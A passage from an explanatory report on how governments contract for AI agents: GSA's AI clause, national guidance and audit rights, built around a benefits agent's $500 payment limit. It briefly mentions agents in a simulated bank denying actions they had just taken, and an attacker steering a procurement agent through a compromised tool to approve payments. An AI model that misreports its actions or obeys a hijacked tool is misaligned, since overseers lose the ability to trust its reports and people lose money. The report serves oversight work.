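A second draft followed in June, retitled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". This narrower clause would apply only when a language model processed government data. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on policy-based refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that GSA pulled back the broad licence, exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, and required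 written notice and a chance to fix problems before it could terminate a contract for cause. Venable (2026) argues that, despite the new title, many provisions still gave the government potentially onerous control over the system itself.

GSA announced the final text of its AI clause on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a class deviation, which is an authorised departure from the published acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA can adopt a class deviation by internal memorandum, without first completing a formal rulemaking. It first issued the memorandum used here, RGO-2026-01 (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*), in January to carry out an order on simplifying procurement, and added the AI clause when it updated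 the memorandum in September.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately in new contracts and may add it to existing ones at their discretion. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule, which would involve another round of public comment. A vendor negotiating a multiyear contract therefore can't be sure that the present wording will last.

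GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6 according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Wiley and Covington both describe the refresh as planned, and neither confirms that it took place. The benefits agency should not assume that a vendor's Schedule contract contains the clause just because the effective date has passed. It can check the contract and ask the contracting officer to add the clause if it is missing.

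### What critics wanted changed

By July, contractors thought the draft had improved but needed more work, according to *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, which included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

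Much of the argument was about which company in the supply chain should carry the duties. BSA, a software trade association, wanted the clause limited to companies that develop language models. It thought companies offering services built on those models probably couldn't comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which publishes its own models, took a different view. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its external affairs chief. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, called it unworkable to pass duties down to the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may not know a contractor is using its model.

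GSA largely adopted Nvidia's test. It is sensible for protecting data, because a company that never receives claimants' files cannot leak them. It works less well for limits on an agent's behaviour, because the developer that trained the model may never handle a claimant's file but may have more influence than anyone else over whether the agent follows its written instructions.

Civil-liberties groups concentrated on the political terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology sent a joint letter that named the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern. GSA removed most of that language but could not remove all of it, because the executive order still binds agencies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, considered the language unworkable both technically and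 contractually. Her response to the removal gives Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, its title.

| Subject | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Which subcontractors the clause reaches | Those in listed roles | Those that do AI work and also handle government data |
| Vetting of subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with documents on the principles on request |
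| Foreign-control rules for open models | Restrictions on open-source components | No duty to pass them down for fully open models or open-source components; open-weight models remain covered |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |

Some objections remained after these changes. The government may still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she could not determine what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor, although the final text leaves less room for this than the drafts did. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

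Tillipman also influenced a definition that matters for agents. She had proposed that GSA protect information that exists because of government use and reveals how the government operates, even if no single record does so alone, and the final text has a similar category called "government usage context". An agent's logs could easily qualify. If they show that about 20 claims a day go to officials for approval, and which ones the officials reject, they reveal a lot about how the benefits agency makes decisions. The agency will want those logs to investigate failures, and the clause gives it a reason to control what the vendor does with the vendor's copy.

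### What the clause gives a buyer of agents

The final text lists agentic systems among the products it covers, along with chatbots, generative assistants and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. The clause applies only if government data goes into the model or comes out of it. As Wiley explains, it does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. The benefits agent is clearly covered, since it reads claimants' files and the agency relies on its output.

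The clause prevails over any conflicting contractor policies or terms of service. This helps agencies that buy commercial software, which often comes with click-through terms the agency did not negotiate. For example, the government's right to test would override a standard term that forbade customers to run benchmarks.

The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for the purchase, a duty known as flow-down. But Wiley also reports that the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. Suppose one company develops the agent's model and licenses it to a second, which hosts it and receives all the claim files. The host is a subcontractor under this definition, but the developer probably isn't if it never receives the agency's data. The developer would then have no duties under the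 clause, even if the $500 limit exists only as an instruction and how reliably the model follows it depends on the developer's training.

The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and has to show compliance through its flow-down terms, records of how it vetted its subcontractors, and attestations, which are subcontractors' formal statements that they comply. An attestation lets the agency hold a subcontractor to its statement. But it is weak evidence about how an agent works, because the company making it has an interest in the answer, and a host could honestly attest that it protects government data without knowing anything about the payment limit.

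A contractor that materially violates the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. This would apply if, for example, a subcontractor sent claimants' files to a company outside the contract. But the clause mainly protects data, so an agent that overpays a claimant by making an unapproved payment of $740 has not necessarily violated it, and the contractor might not have to report the payment within 72 hours. An agency that wants prompt notice of unapproved payments should require it in its order.

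Another provision requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure the model properly when compliance depends on how it is set up and deployed. This could give the agency some useful information about the harness, such as which settings control where data goes. But the duty covers only the clause's own requirements, which don't include the $500 limit.

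In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) explains that the contractor must provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and human reviewers' access. The summary must be available through a documented programming interface and include an administrative audit trail. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, and a contractor that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract may develop it later on a best-effort basis. Zava recommends that buyers retrieve a summary during a pilot to see what is missing.

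For the benefits agency, a detailed summary might help show where the payment limit is enforced. If the model requested a $740 payment and the harness rejected it, some check outside the model was working. If the model stopped to request approval before calling the payment tool, the record shows only that the model stayed within the limit that time, and code may or may not also enforce it. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the agency should not expect it to explain why the model stopped.

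The government may also run automated assessments of the model. Will reports that these can cover bias, truthfulness and safety, as well as "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to include a payment limit. According to Zava, the government can test the system as deployed and configured for the agency's users, and the contractor must use best efforts to provide the tools for this. This is much better than testing the model alone, because the same model can perform quite differently in another harness, as Huyut found with a simulated bank.

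Automated tests are still a poor way to show that a limit almost never fails. Suppose the agency ran 5,000 simulated claims above $500 and the agent handled every one correctly. At the usual 95% confidence level, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% per case. At that rate, the chance of at least one unapproved payment in the agency's next 5,000 real claims above $500 would be 95%. The tests would be very good at catching a badly broken agent, and they might find a faulty rule in code, but the agency could not tell from a clean result which kind of control it had bought.

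Finally, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft tied suspension to performance problems, but the agency no longer has to show one. The right helps only after somebody notices a problem, and using it may leave claimants waiting for money. The agency also needs a practical way to stop the agent, such as revoking its access to the payment service, because the contractual right alone does not stop a payment.

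If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may owe the costs of decommissioning the system. GSA capped that liability at 25% of the affected order's value.

### Whether the contractor must disclose where a guardrail sits

As Wiley, Will and Zava describe it, the clause does not require a contractor to state whether a guardrail is enforced in code or depends on the model. The nearest provision requires a contractor to report a material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints within seven days of identifying the change. A contractor can comply without ever having described its original guardrails. If a vendor moved the $500 rule from its harness into the system prompt, it might consider the agent equally safe, and the agency would have no original description to help it dispute that.

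GSA was much more precise about data than about guardrails. At the end of a contract, the contractor must delete government data and custom developments, and the text lists "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". The clause has no comparable list for guardrails, which could have separated rules in the harness from prompts, trained behaviour and reviewing models. The omission is understandable in a clause about safeguarding data, but it makes compliance poor evidence that an agent will respect a spending limit.

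A vendor could comply with every one of these provisions and still put the $500 limit only in the system prompt. It could protect the claim files, pass the clause down, collect attestations, supply action summaries and do well in the government's tests. Despite the contract's seemingly strict terms, the agency would have bought a model-dependent control.

The agency can require more in its order than the clause does, such as the identity of the component that enforces the limit and the company that operates it. Some vendors will probably object that this information is a trade secret, and the June draft exempted trade secrets from documentation. The objection would be reasonable for source code, but a competitor would seem to gain little from learning that a $500 limit is enforced in the customer's payment service.

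### Defence contracts

Defence purchases fall partly outside these rules. OMB's two memoranda of April 2025 exclude national security systems, and GSA's clause applies to the Defense Department only when it buys through GSA's contracts. The department also uses "other transaction" agreements, which most ordinary procurement rules do not cover, so more of the terms are left to negotiation. It used one for a 2025 deal with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

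In early 2026 one such negotiation broke down. The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says GSA's March draft followed that "very public breakup". The draft's licence for any lawful purpose and its ban on policy-based refusals would have extended the department's position to civilian contracts. In June GSA narrowed the licence and dropped the ban. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by late October GSA had expanded its own agreement with Anthropic, which gives agencies a 40% discount on usage-based prices.

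The dispute reversed the benefits agency's problem, because the vendor wanted limits that the buyer did not. It also mattered here whether a limit was in the licence or in the model's training, since a model trained to refuse a task may keep refusing even if the licence lets the government use it for that task. The March draft banned refusals, so a vendor might have had to retrain its model or supply a different version to comply.

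OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as the Anthropic talks collapsed. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, but kept control of its safety software and limited deployment to the cloud, where it could run that software itself. It can therefore use the software to block requests that the licence appears to allow.

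## What do other public buyers ask for?

Outside the US federal government, public buyers of agents have mostly advice to work from, and little of it is binding. Singapore, the UK, Australia and a group of cybersecurity agencies have each published guidance specifically on agents. It covers agents' actions more directly than GSA's data-protection clause does, and recommends measures such as separate identities for agents, records of what they do and human approval of serious actions. But none of these documents recommends that vendors state which component enforces each limit. US states have done more work on AI contracts in general than on agents.

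### What to ask an outside vendor for

IMDA's framework has the most practical advice for a buyer that cannot see inside a vendor's agent. It treats getting an agent from an outside vendor as a risk factor in its own right, because the buyer may have little visibility of the agent or control over it. IMDA says the contract should set out each side's obligations, for example on security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the buyer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. IMDA also advises buyers to require disclosures about what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to evaluate the vendor's security features, such as scoped API keys, identity tokens for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access history.

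An API key is a secret code that gives one program access to another, and a scoped key gives access to only certain functions. The benefits agency could issue a key that lets the agent look up claims and request payments but not record approvals. An identity token shows which agent is making a request. If the agent logs in as a caseworker instead, the payment service can't distinguish it from the caseworker, and an approval the agent entered would look like a person's. The agency can use keys and tokens to enforce limits in code, so they are more useful to it than a general disclosure about capabilities.

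If the vendor can't supply such features, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house or narrowing the use, for instance by restricting access to sensitive data. A benefits agent has to read claimants' files, so the agency would have to narrow what the agent does instead. One of IMDA's case studies describes a similar restriction at Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary, where agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. Staff validate and approve the memo, and the agents make no credit or onboarding decisions. A benefits agent on this model would work out what the agency owes and leave every payment to an official. The agency would then not need the $500 limit, but it would also lose much of its reason for buying the agent.

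IMDA also wants each organisation to keep a central catalogue of its agents and their permissions. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A caseworker who may authorise payments up to $500 could not set an agent's limit at $2,000.

IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. To check whether people review these actions carefully, it proposes tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. An official at the benefits agency who approved the day's 20 large payments in five minutes probably did not read the files. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be right most of the time.

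All of this is voluntary. IMDA words most of it as things organisations "should consider", and a vendor has to supply a scoped key or a log only if the buyer requires it in the contract.

### When nobody can tell which agent erred

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It includes a hypothetical case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of a decision, such as whether to approve a payment, and the result is wrong. Fragmented logs and the agents' opaque reasoning make it hard to work out which component or design choice caused the error, or who is responsible.

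The benefits agency could easily end up in this position. Suppose one agent reads the claimant's letter, another calculates the award and a third requests the payment, and $740 goes to a claimant who was owed $470. The error could be a misread date, an outdated benefit rate or two swapped digits. If the three agents keep separate logs that don't share a case number, staff may be unable to reconstruct what happened. An official may even have approved the $740, in which case the claimant received the wrong amount even though the limit worked as intended.

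The guidance gives other reasons why such errors are hard to trace. Agents can start sub-agents that operators don't see. The same prompt can lead to different actions, so rerunning a case may not reproduce the mistake. Tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors, and full logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find.

Audit logs can also mislead investigators. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. A unique identity would show investigators which agent acted, but not that an attacker was directing it.

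To reduce these problems, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping unified logs of what passes between agents and readable records of tool use, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. They also recommend independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. The agency's payment service would be a good source for this comparison because it records what was actually paid. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents sometimes denied actions they had just taken, and such a comparison would have exposed the false denials.

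Public bodies disagree about how much an agent's own reasoning adds to these records. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants agents to generate "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" for human review, and its guidance suggests prompting models to think step by step to capture their reasoning. IMDA warns that the logged reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, and GSA's clause includes a similar warning about its action summaries. The warning seems right, so although the reasoning may give an investigator a lead, the agency should use the tool calls and payment records to establish what happened.

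### Approval rules that a prompt could satisfy

The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This rules out an agent that judges which payments are large enough to refer to an official. It doesn't clearly rule out a $500 threshold in the system prompt, because the operator has chosen the threshold and the model only applies it.

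The rest of the advice on limits also mixes different kinds of control. Its guardrails include "do-not-do" rules, deny lists, safety policies at the API, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. A vendor that adopted the whole list would have some firm limits in code, but a vendor could also truthfully claim to follow part of the guidance just by writing "do not pay more than $500 without approval" in a prompt.

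This guidance is not binding, and its disclaimer describes the material as general. Buyers also have to adapt it before they can use it as requirements, because it mainly advises those who develop, supply and operate agents. One item does mention procurement, and points readers to US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. The agency might learn from such a list which payment library the agent uses, but not whether anything would stop an unapproved payment.

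### Is benefits work too risky for an agent?

The guidance also recommends that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that excludes the benefits agent however good its controls are, because claimants' files contain sensitive information and a mistaken payment can be hard to recover from someone who has already spent it.

This puts a US agency in an awkward position. OMB lets agencies use AI to decide benefit claims, subject to its safeguards for high-impact systems. Two of the six agencies that wrote the joint guidance, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, are also part of the federal government. Because OMB's memorandum is policy and the joint guidance is only advice, a federal agency could go ahead but would have to explain why it had set the advice aside.

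The document is not entirely consistent on this point. It gives detailed advice on human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never did high-impact work, and it concludes that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. The recommendation is probably best read as a starting position while testing methods are immature. There is a good case for that caution even when code enforces a limit. A $500 limit caps each unapproved payment but not the total, so 1,000 wrong payments of $480 would cost $480,000 without triggering it.

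An organisation can also divide a job by risk rather than accept or reject it whole. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's account of its own product, but the method is easy to copy. The benefits agency might let its agent answer questions about the status of a claim, require approval for large payments, and keep it away from changes to claimants' bank details.

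### Australia's "musts" and "shoulds"

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum describes its contents as "best practice guidance" that agencies "are expected to apply", but lists the individual criteria under the headings "must" and "should". This makes it firmer than Singapore's advice but weaker than a law or contract term.

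Agencies must make a human accountable for decisions that result from agents, and must maintain human oversight. They should also monitor agents and tools in third-party systems. Each agent must have its own identity and access rights. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires tests of whether agents stay within their constraints, and continuous monitoring once they are in use.

The criteria closest to the $500 limit are only "shoulds". They include listing every tool, specifying how agents may use it, keeping approvals for high-impact tools, and embedding constraints in the "decision logic" so that agents can't bypass approvals. The last would be a strong requirement if "decision logic" meant program code, but a vendor might argue that it includes a detailed prompt. The agency also lists audit logs of agents' and tools' activity under a "should", as an example of good practice.

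The mandatory oversight requirement is also open to interpretation. An agency may use a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. The addendum separately calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But an official who monitors payments as they go out may be too late to stop a wrong one, so a benefits agency would need to specify approval before payment.

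An updated version of Australia's separate policy on the use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), it requires an accountable officer for each use of AI, an entry in an internal register and an impact assessment. The register entry identifies a use of AI, which is not the same as listing what a particular agent may do.

These duties fall on agencies and, as the law firm Maddocks points out, do not extend directly to vendors. An agency therefore has to pass them on by contract, and the government offers optional model clauses for this. For proof-of-concept purchases, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3* advises agencies to require vendors to begin risk and privacy assessments before the trial starts.

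The government's procurement guidance, published alongside the updated policy, advises buyers to set objectives in terms of outcomes rather than prescribe a single technical solution. This shouldn't stop buyers from specifying where a limit sits, though a cautious procurement officer might read it that way. An agency could require that its payment service refuse unapproved payments above $500 without naming a product or model, and any vendor whose agent can work with the service could still bid.

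### UK guidance and a tender for an agent

The UK's main guidance for departments is the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* set out a plan to update its "Buying AI" section in April 2026. The government's digital sourcing playbook, which applies to digital purchases in general, is firmer. Central departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow it or explain why they have not, according to a buyers' guide from the Crown Commercial Service.

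The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's series *AI Insights* (2026) includes guidance on "integrated agents". This guidance is mostly about automations that staff set up for themselves inside office software. A manager should approve each one in writing before anyone activates it, and the department should add it to an inventory with a detailed description of its behaviour. Monitoring should include audits, and no agent should make critical decisions without input from a human expert.

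An inventory entry such as "pays claims, and refers payments above $500 to an official" would describe the agent's behaviour accurately whether the limit is in a prompt or in the payment service. The guidance is less useful for purchased agents. It describes AI systems as "entirely out of our control" when a vendor decides their capabilities. That is too pessimistic, because a buyer that cannot redesign the vendor's model can still withhold a bank login or refuse a payment in its own system.

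The same department's tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025), invited organisations to help develop and pilot an agent in the government's app, at first for people entering or returning to work. The notice appeared on 18 August 2025 and bids closed on 12 September. The contract had an estimated value of £0 and was due to run for a year from October 2025, with a possible extension to April 2027.

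The four-page notice contains no requirements on permissions, logs, approvals or the enforcement of limits. The award criteria are in the tender pack, which may well cover some of these subjects. In the government's announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to proceed at each step only if the technology "can be used in a safe and reliable way". The notice does not explain how the department would judge that. A free pilot also removes one of a buyer's usual means of pressure, because there is no fee to withhold if the agent falls short.

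### What US states put in their contracts

State contracts can lag far behind guidance. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a set of proposals for the Federation of American Scientists, classifies 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate. Transparency provisions, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%.

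These percentages amount to about 200 transparency provisions, slightly less than one per contract, and about 90 on fairness and accountability, fewer than one for every two contracts. The contracts covered AI in general, not just agents. A count is also a poor measure of strength, since one well-written audit clause can protect a buyer better than several vague ones. Even so, many of these states' agencies would probably struggle to find a term entitling them to learn how a payment limit works.

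Weak terms can last for years and spread to other contracts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center collected a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, which lasted seven years on average. More than four in five went through a cooperative programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. A gap or a good clause in the first contract can therefore appear in dozens of others.

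Kim and Kesari give the example of MiDAS, a Michigan benefits agency's system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. They put its false-positive rate at 93% and report that neither the original contract nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. They argue that such clauses could have exposed the problem earlier, which is plausible if someone at the agency had used them. In Idaho, a state agency refused to disclose how it allocated benefits because it considered the formula a vendor's trade secret. A vendor could make the same argument about its harness.

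Kim and Kesari propose standard contract clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet that vendors must complete before they win or renew a contract. States could adopt all three under their existing procurement powers but are not required to. San José already uses a version of this process. Its Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk requests quickly but carries out an impact assessment and requires a vendor fact sheet for high-risk ones. The city also founded the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that released a fact sheet and standard clauses for others to use (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The coalition has since grown from more than 150 agencies to about 900.

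The fact sheet that Kim and Kesari propose would cover training data, performance, known limitations, bias audits, updates, data retention and human oversight. It has no entry for the tools an agent can use or for what stops it from misusing them. A vendor could mention the $500 approval rule in the human oversight entry without explaining how it is enforced.

The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on procurement, recommends in its checklist for state buyers that they run a paid pilot before full deployment and ask for real-world data instead of results from controlled benchmarks. The benefits agency could use the pilot to attempt forbidden payments as well as ordinary ones. IMDA similarly tells organisations, in its case study on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, to attempt disallowed actions and check that the restrictions work.

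### Who asks for what

IMDA comes closest to asking vendors where limits are enforced. Its OpenClaw case study recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, but this does not require vendors to disclose where they have put their limits. The table compares the documents that deal specifically with agents, plus the proposed fact sheet for US states. It includes both demands on vendors and measures the buyer would carry out itself. A dash means that the item is not in the document.

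| Document | Status | List of permissions | Logs | Human approval points | Statement of where each limit is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework, Singapore | Voluntary | Central catalogue of agents and their permissions | Tool calls and access history | High-stakes and irreversible actions, including payments | — |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommendations | Registry of agents and their roles; approved list of tools | Agents' actions and tool use | High-impact actions | — |
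| Digital Transformation Agency addendum, Australia | Agencies "are expected to apply" it | Tools each agent needs ("should") | Activity across agents and tools ("should") | Oversight ("must"); approvals for high-impact tools ("should") | — |
| *AI Insights* on integrated agents, UK | Guidance | Inventory of agents' behaviour, not permissions | — | Written sign-off before activation; human experts for critical decisions | — |
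| Department for Science, Innovation & Technology tender notice, UK | Public notice for one pilot | — | — | — | — |
| Kim and Kesari's fact sheet, US states | Proposal | — | — | Description of oversight mechanisms | — |

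## What does a contractual audit right let a buyer see?

Even if the vendor has never told the agency where the $500 limit sits, the agency may be able to find out if its contract includes an audit right. An audit right lets the buyer or its auditor inspect the purchased system, test it or obtain records about it. These rights vary widely. One contract might entitle the agency only to a yearly certificate, while another might let the agency's auditor read the code that checks each payment.

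An audit right is also of limited use unless the contract sets a requirement the auditor can check. Suppose the contract requires the agent to get approval for amounts above $500 but doesn't say how the limit must be enforced. An auditor may find that the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt. That is important for the agency to know, but the vendor has not broken the contract and does not have to change anything. The agency needs a term that states where the limit must be enforced, as well as the right to audit.

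### The parts of an audit clause

An audit clause normally names who may audit: the buyer's own staff, an outside firm, or a public body such as a national audit office. Few benefits agencies employ anyone who can read a vendor's harness, so permission to bring in an outside expert probably helps them more than permission to visit the vendor's offices.

The clause also sets out when an audit may take place, such as once a year, after an incident or after a major change to the product. If an agency is allowed only one audit a year and uses it in January, it cannot demand another when an unapproved payment goes out in February.

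Most problems with audit rights concern their scope. A clause about "books and records" will get the agency invoices and accounts, but a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover configuration files. To investigate the $500 limit, the agency would want the clause to list the logs of tool calls, the harness's configuration and system prompt, the code that applies the limit, and the results of the vendor's own tests. Some audit rights cover only data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such rights to enforce a ban on training models with the customer's data. An agency with only that right could check what the vendor did with claimants' files, but not how the system would handle a $740 payment.

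Most clauses require notice, which gives the vendor time to prepare and to clean up problems before the audit. They usually specify who pays, and an agency that must pay for the vendor's staff time as well as its own auditor may never use the right. Confidentiality terms can stop the agency from sharing what it finds, even with another agency that has bought the same product.

Subcontractors are harder to audit because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The vendor cannot give the buyer access to a model developer's records if it has no right to see them itself. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to secure the right to approve companies that process their data for the vendor, to require the vendor to pass its duties down to those companies, and to make the vendor responsible for what they do. It also warns that the model supplier's terms may conflict with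 the customer's needs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen existing information gaps between the model's provider, the company that builds the system and the deployer.

This matters most if the limit is only an instruction in a prompt, because much of the evidence about how reliably the model follows it then belongs to the model's developer.

### What each level of access could show

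Until recently, outside auditors of leading AI models mostly had black-box access, meaning that they could only send a model queries and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little and contrasted it with two other kinds of access. White-box access opens up a model's inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers set during training), which lets auditors mount stronger attacks and train the model further to see how it changes. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. Because evaluations differ so much with the access allowed, Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose which kinds they had.

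*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Black-box access can be necessary and still not be enough. But both papers are mainly about judging models, and the deepest access is not the most useful for checking a spending limit in an agent.

If a buyer can see only the agent's outputs, a single unapproved payment on a test claim proves that the limit can fail. If the tests find no such payment, the buyer still can't tell whether code or a prompt produced that result. The same is true of the government's tests under GSA's clause.

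The agency would learn much more from logs and configuration. The logs could show that the harness rejected a $740 request and which rule it applied. The configuration would include the system prompt, the permission settings and the definition of the payment tool. If that definition has an "approved" field for the model to fill in, the auditor has probably found a mixed control. The auditor cannot tell from the definition whether the code then compares the field with the agency's own approval records.

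An auditor with access to the source code could settle that by tracing every route to a payment, checking that each one passes through the rule, and seeing where the approval comes from. But the vendor may be running a different version of the code from the one the auditor reads. Black-box access is valuable here because the test claims go through the system in use. Reading the rule and then watching the live system apply it gives an auditor far better evidence than either step alone.

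Access to the model's internals would help least. Specialists might use it to study how the model responds to an instruction about approvals, and perhaps to find inputs that make the model ignore it. They would not find a firm $500 limit in the weights, and most vendors could not grant this access because the model belongs to another company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work from models to whole companies. It proposes that auditors of leading AI developers examine staff interviews, governance records and security practices as well as the technology, and it grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. If that is right, any audit the agency can commission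 today will rely partly on the vendor's honesty about what it is running.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI assessments, so they have some interest in a larger market for them. This makes their account of what audits cannot yet do more credible, since describing those limits does little to help sell audits.

### The EU's model clauses

A public buyer that needs an audit clause can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template that public bodies can attach to a contract. It is a working document for a network of public buyers and does not represent the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains that the clauses are non-binding and that a lighter version exists for systems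 that are not high-risk. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* reports that the accompanying commentary suggests including audit mechanisms even for systems with no clear risk.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, but legislators have postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a European benefits agency has to get most of these protections through its contract.

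The table sets the EU's audit and record-keeping terms beside those of an Australian template, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*.

| Part of the clause | EU model clauses for high-risk AI | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | The buyer or an independent auditor | Anyone the buyer authorises in writing; the Auditor-General |
| When | Once a calendar year, or in relation to a substantial modification | No set frequency; "reasonable prior notice" |
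| What they can see | All information the buyer requires to assess compliance; staff interviews; the supplier's premises | Premises, records and copies of any relevant material |
| Logs | Supplier keeps those it controls and hands them over at the end; real-time access is optional | Seller gives access "at all times" during the contract |
| Source code | Optional, to explain individual decisions | Optional, around acceptance tests and with each update |
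| Who pays | Buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the supplier, but no fee if the supplier has failed to comply | Each side pays its own costs, with an exception for material overcharging |
| Confidentiality | Buyer may publish the conclusions | Auditors may have to sign a confidentiality deed |

Once the EU clauses are in a contract, the buyer sets a reasonable period for fixing any defects an audit finds, and a supplier that does not fix them in that time is in default. The audit article does not mention subcontractors, but the supplier's technical documentation must describe any third-party models or tools the supplier used and their licences.

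That documentation must also explain "how software components build on or feed into each other". A good description of the benefits agent would show the model, the harness and the payment service, and might well show which one applies the limit. But a diagram with an arrow from the harness to the payment service would arguably meet this requirement, even if neither checked the amount.

The agency can close this gap itself, because one of the template's annexes is left blank for the technical measures that ensure human oversight. If the agency wrote there that its own payment service must enforce the $500 limit, enforcing it in that service would become a contractual duty that the yearly audit could check.

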